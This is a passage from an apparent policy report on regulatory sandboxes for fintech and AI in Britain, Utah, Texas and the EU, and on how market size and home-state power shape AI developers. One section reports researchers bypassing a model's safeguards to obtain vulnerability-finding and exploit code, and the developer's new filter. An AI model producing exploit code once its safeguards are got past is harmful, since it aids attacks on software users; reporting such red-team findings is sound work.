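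Selection could still distort these results, because the FCA chooses firms it considers innovative and investors may like the same firms for the same reasons. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that selection is not random, but they found no difference in fundraising trends before entry and few differences between the groups in characteristics such as age and location. Comparing early entrants with later ones also removes much of the problem, because the FCA chose both groups.

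Some of the increase in funding might have happened without the sandbox, even when firms are compared with those that entered a year later. A firm can enter only when it is ready to test, which is also when it has a product to show investors and needs money to launch it. The later entrants were probably at an earlier stage.

Hellmann and colleagues found no such increase. They matched each participant with a fast-growing start-up of the same age and industry. Participants averaged 22 employees and raised money in 17 per cent of quarters, while the matched firms averaged 11 employees and raised money in 13 per cent. But participants had raised money in 20 per cent of quarters before entering the sandbox and in 16 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the sandbox mainly selects good firms and does little to speed them up. Their fundraising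 sample had only 38 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also note that the two studies handled firms' characteristics differently.

The study did find benefits for other firms. Two to three quarters after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry, and after a year more companies there raised money. One possible reason is that later firms can copy a solution the regulator has already accepted. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. However, an industry that was about to grow might have attracted both sandbox applicants and other newcomers anyway.

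Failures are harder to count. In the first two groups, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Nine of those never managed to test, some because they could not find the partners they needed. Another firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. The FCA published these figures in October 2017, too early to show how many firms failed after leaving. A later version of the Cornelli study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), found that entering the sandbox improved firms' chances of survival.

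These results all concern benefits to firms, and none measures whether the FCA gained influence. They suggest that firms might accept the FCA's conditions because a place in the sandbox attracts investors. But the FCA can use this as leverage only before it admits a firm, and the benefit seems to fade within two years.

### What the regulator and the firms learned

The best evidence on the relationship itself comes from Lauren Fahy's doctoral research on the sandbox. For *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), Fahy interviewed 21 firms, 15 of which had taken part in the sandbox, collected questionnaires from 32, and analysed the FCA's publications about it. All the interviewees came from small or medium-sized companies.

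The sandbox was less permissive than many firms expected. The FCA could adjust how firms complied with its own rules, but could not exempt them from British or European financial law, or from tax and privacy rules. More than half of the interviewees said the test was mainly about whether the product could be legal, rather than whether the technology worked. A third of the firms that answered the questionnaire wanted to make sure they complied with the law, while half as many wanted cheaper or faster authorisation.

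The FCA did most of its learning before the tests began. Firms explained their technology at length, proposed how existing rules might apply and listed risks. Officials responded with broad guidance and hints. A regulator that waits for a finished product sees much less of this reasoning and has to ask for changes after the firm has paid for the design.

Several firms redesigned their products after these conversations. In its application, one firm had described its product as something the FCA would never have allowed, and it later realised that the product belonged in another legal category. Others simplified their business models so that fewer rules applied. These changes are ambiguous evidence of influence, since a firm may be making its product safer or just avoiding a demanding rule.

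Insurance gives a clearer example. Some start-ups wanted to provide the insurance themselves, but many could not meet the financial requirements for insurers, and the FCA did not lower them. These firms could instead sell policies backed by an established insurer. The regulator's power here came from the ordinary authorisation rules, which would also have stopped the firms from providing their own insurance outside the sandbox.

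The FCA reports that about a third of the firms that tested in the first group significantly changed their business models before launching more widely. It does not say how many did so at the regulator's request. Customers' reactions to prices and features must explain some of the changes.

### Whether closeness softened supervision

Critics worry that the sandbox makes regulatory capture more likely. Firms do much of the work of defining compliance for a new product, in private conversations with officials whose job is to encourage innovation. Fahy notes that letting financial firms work out the details of their own regulation contributed to the global financial crisis. Firms that drop out don't have to explain publicly what went wrong, so outsiders cannot easily check what the FCA accepted or refused.

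Another concern is *riskwashing*, or making a product look safe through a superficial check. Some firms told Fahy that banks and investors took them more seriously as soon as the FCA admitted them, before any test. In one case, an insurer hesitated to work with a start-up until the two visited the FCA together and officials encouraged the insurer to go ahead. An official who has vouched for a firm in this way may find it awkward to refuse it full authorisation later.

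Defenders can reply that the FCA still makes that decision, and that a place in the sandbox does not guarantee approval. Christopher Woolard, then a senior FCA official, said in 2018 that there were "no favourites" and "no free passes". But most firms in the first group that had a restricted authorisation later received a full one. That could mean the sandbox prepared them well, or that the FCA found it hard to turn down firms it had helped.

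Fahy's interviews partly support the defenders. Most firms described the process as demanding, and several said it was no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation. They complained that officials would not compromise on rules or challenge the habits of established banks, such as giving customers all their documents on paper. Firms also trusted the innovation team much more than they trusted the rest of the FCA, and some former participants were nervous about returning with new products. Any closeness that developed in the sandbox does not seem to have extended to the enforcement staff.

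But these accounts come from the firms, which had little reason to say that the FCA had been too lenient with them. A better test would compare customers' losses or later penalties at former participants with those at similar firms that did not take part. Fahy could not make this comparison and concludes that the study can neither confirm nor rule out riskwashing.

Staffing may matter as much as attitude. Some firms said that experienced, fairly senior officials ran the first groups, and that the more junior officials who took over later knew less law and had less authority to make decisions. A regulator with less experienced staff depends more on the firm's own explanation of its product, even if nobody intends to be lenient.

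### Leaving the country and changing the rules

None of these studies set out to measure whether participants later moved abroad. The sandbox may have made expansion abroad easier, because the FCA introduced some firms to regulators in other countries and admission attracted foreign investors. As with New York's BitLicense, however, a firm that moves its headquarters abroad generally still needs FCA authorisation to keep selling regulated products to British customers.

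There is better evidence that sandbox tests influenced general policy, at least on digital currencies. Seventeen of the firms in the first two groups used distributed ledgers, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies. The FCA saw how fees, delays and swings in value could limit these firms' services. In 2018 Woolard called this experience "invaluable" in developing a common approach to cryptoassets with other British authorities. Several firms also told Fahy that their tests had informed the FCA's position on particular products.

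This influence runs in both directions. A third of the firms that answered the questionnaire said they wanted to help the FCA improve the regulation of products like theirs. These firms may well have had useful knowledge, but they also had an interest in the result. The FCA also did not choose representative firms for its tests or set up control groups to compare different rules, so it could easily draw too general a lesson from one careful start-up with a few hundred customers.

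Some lessons were difficult to act on. Banks refused accounts to sandbox firms, especially those that used distributed ledgers or wanted to handle payments, and some firms could not test as planned. The FCA criticised what looked like blanket refusals, but banks did not have to accept a start-up as a customer just because the regulator supported it through the sandbox.

### Testing AI

The FCA has extended this approach to AI with two schemes. The Supercharged Sandbox, which it launched with Nvidia in 2025, is for firms still experimenting. It offers them computing power, datasets and mentoring, according to the FCA's *AI Sprint summary*. AI Live Testing is for firms that are almost ready to use a system with real customers or in their own operations. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help these firms check their risk controls and plan how they will monitor the system.

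AI Live Testing is small. Seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in October 2025, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing*. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists eight more in April 2026, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-scoring company Experian. The scheme gives the FCA an early look at systems that it might otherwise have examined only after something went wrong. The FCA did not need the scheme to gain power over many of the participants, because they are large companies that it already supervised.

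Participants can also influence the regulator. The FCA advertises "a chance to shape best practice" among the scheme's benefits. This is a fair exchange if it leads to better guidance, but large banks will have more chances to make their case than the consumers or smaller competitors affected by that guidance.

The FCA has not yet published an evaluation. In *FS25/5* (2025), it promised one for the first quarter of 2027. The clearest product so far is a set of examples of good and poor practice that it published in October 2026. In *AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA draws these examples from its ordinary supervision and contacts with industry as well as from both AI schemes, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

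The examples add no new requirements. The FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI, but firms had struggled to apply the existing ones, and a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to examine firms' use of AI more closely and advises firms to compare their practice with the examples. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers also expect enforcement, after the FCA found failings at more than 200 companies. If these lawyers are right, lessons from a few volunteers could help set the standard for the whole industry, but the FCA's power to enforce it will come from its general authority over financial firms.

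That authority mostly does not cover the companies that build the models. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit. The regulator could only ask their providers to add clear disclaimers when the chatbots give financial information, and it set no deadline. In an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44 per cent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that such information was regulated.

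The FCA can influence developers indirectly through the banks, because it holds banks responsible for AI services they buy from other companies. A bank that has to explain a system's decisions will want information from the system's developer, and can choose a competitor if the developer refuses. Firms may struggle to get this information. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* lists the transparency of outside companies' models among the concerns respondents raised about the scheme. How much a developer will disclose probably depends on how much business the banks bring, and a small test gives it little reason to change a model it sells worldwide.

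In November 2026 the FCA began to address technology companies more directly. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the FCA's expectations for technology providers and social media platforms, as well as financial firms, that want to offer AI agents in financial services. The FCA also plans to work with leading AI developers on how agents should prove their identity and who should answer for their actions. The FCA will have much more power over a developer that launches a tool specifically for financial advice, because the tool would probably need the FCA's authorisation.

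## Utah, Texas and the European Union: sandboxes for AI

Utah's sandbox goes further than the FCA's, which cannot exempt firms from British law. Since 2024, an office in the state's commerce department has signed contracts with individual companies in which regulators agree not to enforce particular state rules against them in return for safeguards and data. Texas has had a similar scheme since January 2026, and the European Union also requires its members to set up sandboxes. Companies can join without building anything there, so these governments' leverage has to come from the permission alone.

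### How Utah relaxes a rule

The law behind the scheme, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", in which the office chooses a use of AI, studies its risks and recommends laws. The office must report its findings to a legislative committee before the end of November each year.

A company whose product conflicts with a state rule can apply for a *regulatory mitigation agreement*. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the head of the agency that enforces the rule must sign it. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by a year each time. The agreement can lift the rule completely, cap the fines for breaking it, or give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty. In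 2026 the legislature added the joint interpretation agreement, which only clarifies how a rule applies to an AI product.

Applying to Utah's sandbox takes a lot of work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes a short proposal of up to ten pages, followed by one of 20 to 50 pages or more. If the product is medical, clinical and technical experts outside the office review the longer proposal. Officials then test the product themselves and try to make it fail. The guidance also lets participants include "a request and justification for a legislative change" in their annual report, so a company can join in the hope of changing the rule permanently.

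### What Doctronic agreed to

Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and sells $39 video visits with doctors in all 50 states. It wanted its AI to renew patients' existing prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Its contract with Utah, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025. The state announced the contract in January 2026.

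Utah normally reserves such decisions for licensed professionals. Under the contract, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice and relaxes some of its rules on remote medicine. It also agrees not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and patients keep their right to sue.

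A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
3. It asks whether the medicine is working, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in the patient's health.
4. It either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

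The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew only drugs on an agreed list, which had 191 entries. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would check each renewal afterwards, and after that the company would review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Doctronic must report to the office each month how many requests its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients. It cannot sell patients' data or advertise its participation without the office's consent.

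Either side can end the contract at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. The office can also require more safeguards during the trial. This is almost the opposite of a stabilisation promise, because Doctronic has no right to keep its permission even if it does everything it agreed to.

That gives Utah strong control over the trial but much less over the company. If the office cancelled the contract, Doctronic would lose a new service in a state of about 3.5 million people. It would keep its health assistant and video visits, which the contract does not cover. It could also look for another host, and had already talked to regulators in Arizona, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

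### The first results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system could exploit, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most benefits were due to be measured in later phases.

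Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would accept about 655 of them, and the second would accept about 43 more. Neither would accept the remaining 22:

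**720 × (1 − 0.97) ≈ 22**

In the final phase, those 22 renewals would go to the pharmacy unless the system had improved or a pharmacist objected. Most might be harmless, since a doctor who wants more information has not necessarily found a mistake. Doctors also thought the AI was too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription for medical reasons. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

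The way the 97 per cent figure was calculated favours the company, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about an important symptom, the doctor reading its notes might not notice the omission. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement between an AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use alone. It points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

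Doctronic argues in its proposal to the state that ordinary care is less thorough than this objection implies. Clinicians often renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without any contact with the patient, and all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their territory. The fair comparison would be with the care patients get now, including those who run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment. The trial has no comparison group to measure this, at least in its first phase. The office has begun an independent review of the doctors' judgements.

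### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board called for an immediate suspension. The board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was in use (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

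The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that officials retained "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the trial on its own.

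The protest still had some effect. The office set up a working group with the board, which now sees medical proposals before the office approves them. The office also plans to have third parties vet new proposals. It has changed Doctronic's terms too, but does not say whether the board prompted this. Butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, are no longer on the list. To reach the second phase, the company now needs 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines instead of 250 in total, and the office must still approve the move. If there are nine groups, as the classes in the drug list suggest, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

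Doctronic accepted these changes and stayed. It wants permission to add more drugs, including some injectable ones, and it needs the office's agreement before it can send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's prior approval. Utah therefore has something valuable to grant at each stage of the trial, as California does with its robotaxi permits. But the terms were easy to accept, so we cannot tell from them how much Utah could ask for. The first twelve months ended in October 2026, and it is not clear whether the office has extended the trial.

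TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The office answers that patients can still sue and that a licensed doctor stands behind every renewal. But the contract largely shields that doctor from professional discipline for being the named prescriber, so patients may have to rely on the courts.

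The office has set stricter requirements for later applicants. Nolla Health, which prescribes creams for mild acne, began a trial in autumn 2026. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's starts new treatments. According to the office, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the company cannot advance until the AI and the doctors agree at least 95 per cent of the time. Doctronic's AI, which agreed with the first doctor 91 per cent of the time, would have failed that test. Companies in Nolla's category must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full review by doctors.

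### From a chatbot trial to a chatbot law

The laboratory's first subject was mental health. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that when the laboratory opened in July 2024, one participant hoped that sharing information with the state would give companies a "better opportunity" to shape policy. On 2 December the office signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, which was developing an app that schools could offer to teenagers. Under the agreement, the company had to refer severe cases to trusted adults. If the app engaged in conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold, the company had 30 days to correct the problem.

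In March 2025 Utah's governor signed H.B. 452, which regulates mental-health chatbots. The law limits what companies may do with users' personal information and requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI. A company that adopts and files a detailed safety policy also gains a defence against some charges of practising without a licence. ElizaChat's agreement had addressed the same uncertainty about licensing, but only for that company.

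The office counts H.B. 452 among the laws it supported. Its director, Zachary Boyd, and Nina de Lacy, a researcher at the Huntsman Mental Health Institute, wrote a journal commentary that, according to the institute, traces the law's approach to the state's review of mental-health AI. The review included clinicians and people with experience of mental illness. Boyd has an interest in showing that the office is useful, but the order of events and the overlap in content support the account.

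The dates also suggest that the trial contributed little. The legislature met seven weeks after ElizaChat signed and finished its session on 7 March 2025, too soon for a 12-month trial to show how teenagers fared with the app. Legislators could still learn from the consultation and from problems that arose while the office negotiated the agreement. A state could have held the consultation without hosting a trial, although the prospect of relief gave companies a reason to explain their products candidly.

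H.B. 452 is more durable than Utah's contract with ElizaChat. A company can leave the laboratory by giving notice, but the law applies to any company that supplies a mental health chatbot to people in Utah, including those that never joined. The law mainly covers products that seem to offer therapy, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if many people tell the chatbot about their depression.

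### Texas and the European Union

Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. To join, a company must describe its system, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it will limit any harm. For up to 36 months, the state's attorney general and agencies cannot punish it for breaking rules they have waived. They cannot waive the act's own bans, such as those on AI designed to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. The state can remove a participant whose system puts the public at undue risk. It is not clear which companies, if any, have joined.

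A sandbox under the European Union's AI Act mostly helps a company comply with rules that still apply, whereas Texas and Utah lift rules that a company would otherwise break. The company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, regulators cannot fine it under the act for a breach during the trial, but it remains liable for damage to other people. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance.

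| | Utah | Texas | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Office of AI Policy, with the agency whose rule it relaxes | Department of Information Resources | National authorities |
| Time limit | 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year | 36 months, longer for good cause | Set for each project |
| Reporting | Monthly | Quarterly | Set in the plan, with a final report by the authority |
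| Protection | Named state rules do not apply | No punishment under waived state rules | No fines under the AI Act for following guidance in good faith |

Every EU country originally had to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or with other countries. Amendments in 2026 postponed the deadline to August 2027. Spain started early and chose twelve high-risk systems for its pilot in 2025. Denmark also opened a sandbox before the deadline, focused on data protection.

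The EU's approach may give a host more lasting influence than Utah's. A Spanish company that leaves the sandbox still has to comply with the AI Act to sell a high-risk system anywhere in the union, so the authority's advice remains useful. When a trial in Utah ends, the company has to stop or persuade the legislature to change the law. The state can bargain over that change once. If the new law permits the activity without conditions, later companies will have little reason to share data or accept extra requirements.

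### The developers that stay outside

Utah's participants each use AI to provide a particular service. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, Dentacor joined after ElizaChat did, to help diagnose dental conditions. Legion Health has an agreement to renew prescriptions for mental-health patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists August AI, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design physical therapy programmes. Two large hospital groups, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, signed agreements in October 2026, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). None of these organisations is a leading developer of general-purpose models.

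Model developers have little to gain from joining Utah's sandbox. The state requires a licence to prescribe medicine or treat depression but not to train or release a language model, so it has no comparable rule to waive for them. The office says it welcomes applications from any regulated field, and attributes the concentration in health care partly to how heavily the state regulates it. To attract model developers to its sandbox, a host would first have to impose a rule they found burdensome.

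The EU has such rules, but the European Commission enforces the ones for general-purpose models, while national authorities run the sandboxes. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the recent amendments included an EU-level sandbox for companies that build both a general-purpose model and the product based on it. That design comes closer to reaching the companies whose training and release decisions matter most.

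A host can put some pressure on an outside developer through the companies in its sandbox, as the FCA can through banks. For example, Utah could require every medical participant to show how the underlying model performed in safety tests. A large developer might hand over existing results so that a trial with a few hundred patients could go ahead, but it would hardly delay a release for that.

Otherwise, the host has to use ordinary law. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of AI in some consumer transactions, and Texas's bans cover developers that have never applied to its sandbox. These powers come from a government's authority over what companies sell to its residents, not from hosting a trial, though a trial can help officials write better rules.

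### Whether states compete to waive rules

Supporters see sandboxes as a way to learn before legislating. When Utah's office opened, officials told KSL that government and innovators would work together on the rules that would protect the public. Boyd later told Government Technology that the office had learned a lot in its first year, and ElizaChat was sharing data with the state. Companies that might hide a problem from an enforcement agency have some reason to discuss it with an office that can excuse them. Utah also publishes its contracts, so outsiders can examine its trials more easily than the FCA's private discussions with firms.

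States may compete for companies by waiving more rules and checking less. Doctronic's founders praised Utah for having the "most mature AI sandbox", and said that Texas and Wyoming offer similar relief. The law firm Hooper Lundy adds Arizona and Delaware to the list. A state that insists on a long trial may lose companies to a neighbour that does not. In Utah, the same office recruits companies, supervises them and recommends changes in the law, so a failed trial would also reflect badly on the office.

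Utah has so far avoided a race to the bottom. It tightened Doctronic's terms during the trial and set a higher bar for Nolla, and companies kept applying. An early agreement with Utah may be valuable partly because officials have examined the product, much as Paxos benefited from New York's demanding supervision. That could change if several states offered the same relief with fewer conditions.

The evaluations remain weak, as Doctronic's first results show. The law requires the office to audit participants, and the office now says independent auditors will examine records of the AI's decisions. These checks will matter most when the office decides whether a company may stop asking doctors for approval in advance.

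### What Washington can take away

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's trial raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needs federal approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the prescription-renewal trial, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The value of Utah's permission therefore depends partly on the FDA's choice not to act, which the agency could reverse.

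In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. A federal sandbox could remove the uncertainty that Gerke describes. It could also draw companies away from the states. A federal waiver would be useful across the country, and a company that had one would have less need to agree to file monthly reports with Utah.

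Pre-emption would affect the states more directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. President Trump revived the effort that December with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace many of them with a national framework. As of that spring, Congress had passed neither general pre-emption nor the Cruz bill.

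Broad federal pre-emption would take away much of what a sandbox can offer, because a state cannot waive rules that no longer apply. The effect on Utah would depend on the law's wording. Most of Utah's agreements concern licences for doctors and therapists, which long predate AI, and a federal law aimed only at AI regulation might not affect them. Texas has more at risk, because a federal law could override the bans in the same act that created its sandbox.

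Federal opposition has limited Utah's influence over AI developers. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed H.B. 286, which would have required developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing serious risks and protecting children. The White House told legislators that it opposed the bill, and it did not pass. Welcoming AI companies early had given Utah a say in how an acne app treats patients, but not enough influence to make the largest developers publish safety plans.

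## Market size and home-state control as rival sources of influence

California got the safety plans that Utah could not. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents. California has about 39 million people to Utah's 3.5 million, which gives it a *market-size effect*, meaning influence from controlling access to many customers. It also has a home state's authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters there. Early trials do not explain the difference between the two states, and influence that seems to come from hosting them may really come from market size or home-state authority.

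### How a large market's rules spread

California can set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country if the federal government permits it. Carmakers want to sell there, and often find it cheaper to build all their cars to the stricter limits than to run two production lines. The political scientist David Vogel named this the *California effect* in the 1990s. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described the same pattern in the European Union as the *Brussels effect*.

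Bradford sets demanding conditions for a rule to spread beyond the market that adopts it. The market must be large, and its government must be willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The company must be unable to escape the rule by moving, and making separate versions for different markets must be impractical or too expensive. If any condition fails, the rule may stay local or the company may withdraw its product.

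A company facing a new EU rule can follow it everywhere, keep a separate European version, or stop selling the product in Europe. The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures, $ million | Safety tests on the model | Extra paperwork | Retraining on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the rule in the EU | 20 | 20 | 600 |
| Extra cost of following it everywhere else | 5 | 10 | 2,000 |
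| Extra cost of a separate EU version | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Profit lost by withdrawing from the EU | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cheapest choice | Follow it everywhere | Follow it only in the EU | Withdraw |

A larger European market would raise the value in the fourth row and could keep the company from withdrawing in the last case. It would not make the company extend the paperwork to other countries, because a separate version would still be cheap. A data centre in Europe would change even less, because the company could stop selling a product to Europeans and keep using the data centre to serve customers elsewhere.

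### What developers did about the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the act presumes that the model carries *systemic risk*, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

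A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk.

It is hard to tell how much this changed what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, and sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write them. The training-data summaries and the reports to the AI Office are newer. There is little public evidence that any developer has trained a model differently because of the act.

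The products that companies withheld are easier to see. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its licences for Llama 3.2 that September and Llama 4 the following April excluded companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. Meta launched its AI assistant there in March 2025, well over a year after the American launch, and at first offered only text chat. Apple held its AI features back from European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms.

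These decisions came before the rules on general-purpose models took effect, and they had more to do with data protection and competition law. They still show that market size gives limited influence, since Meta could withhold one line of products from the whole EU while keeping Facebook and Instagram there. Meta also had data centres in Sweden (since 2013), Denmark and Ireland, but hosting them did not get local companies a licence for the models.

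Researchers disagree about whether the AI Act will have a Brussels effect. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, summarise both positions. Christoph argues that AI rules spread less easily than privacy rules did. Companies rebuilt their data systems to satisfy European privacy law, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda expects the code to become a worldwide baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising models for each market is expensive.

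The two nearly agree about the most capable models, since Christoph makes an exception for rules that eventually require changes to the model. But even if compliance is cheap, one government's rules may not spread abroad. Lancieri and colleagues expect no Brussels effect for AI, because other governments have too much at stake to let a foreign one set the rules. They predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation.

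### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the American government used its power as a home state to cut off worldwide access to two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

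The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. The company later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

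On 26 June the department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

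In less than three weeks, the government obtained a change to a frontier model for users everywhere and an earlier look at future ones. No host in the earlier cases had obtained anything similar from a frontier developer. The new filter probably cost Anthropic far less than losing its best product would have, so the episode does not show how expensive a change it would have accepted.

The order's legal basis was less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic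 negotiated instead, and the department lifted the controls before the end of the month.

Washington could also influence developers without a formal order. HSF Kramer notes that the administration reportedly asked OpenAI that same June to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI did so, and such a request carries more weight when the developer has just seen what happened to a competitor.

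### Why hosting offered no remedy

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that the news was a "wake-up call" for Europe. A few days later, leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use the models despite the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

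Permits gave host governments no leverage in this dispute, because withdrawing a permit can only make a company stop, and these governments wanted Anthropic to continue. Hosting data centres gave them little more, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever its servers were. A host could have threatened to cut power to American companies' data centres, but most of those companies had no part in the dispute, and none could lift the order.

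The American government had already extended its power to data stored abroad. Lancieri and colleagues recount that a court ruled Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Many countries are exposed to such laws. Richardson and colleagues found that in 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the data-centre investment that could be linked to an operator.

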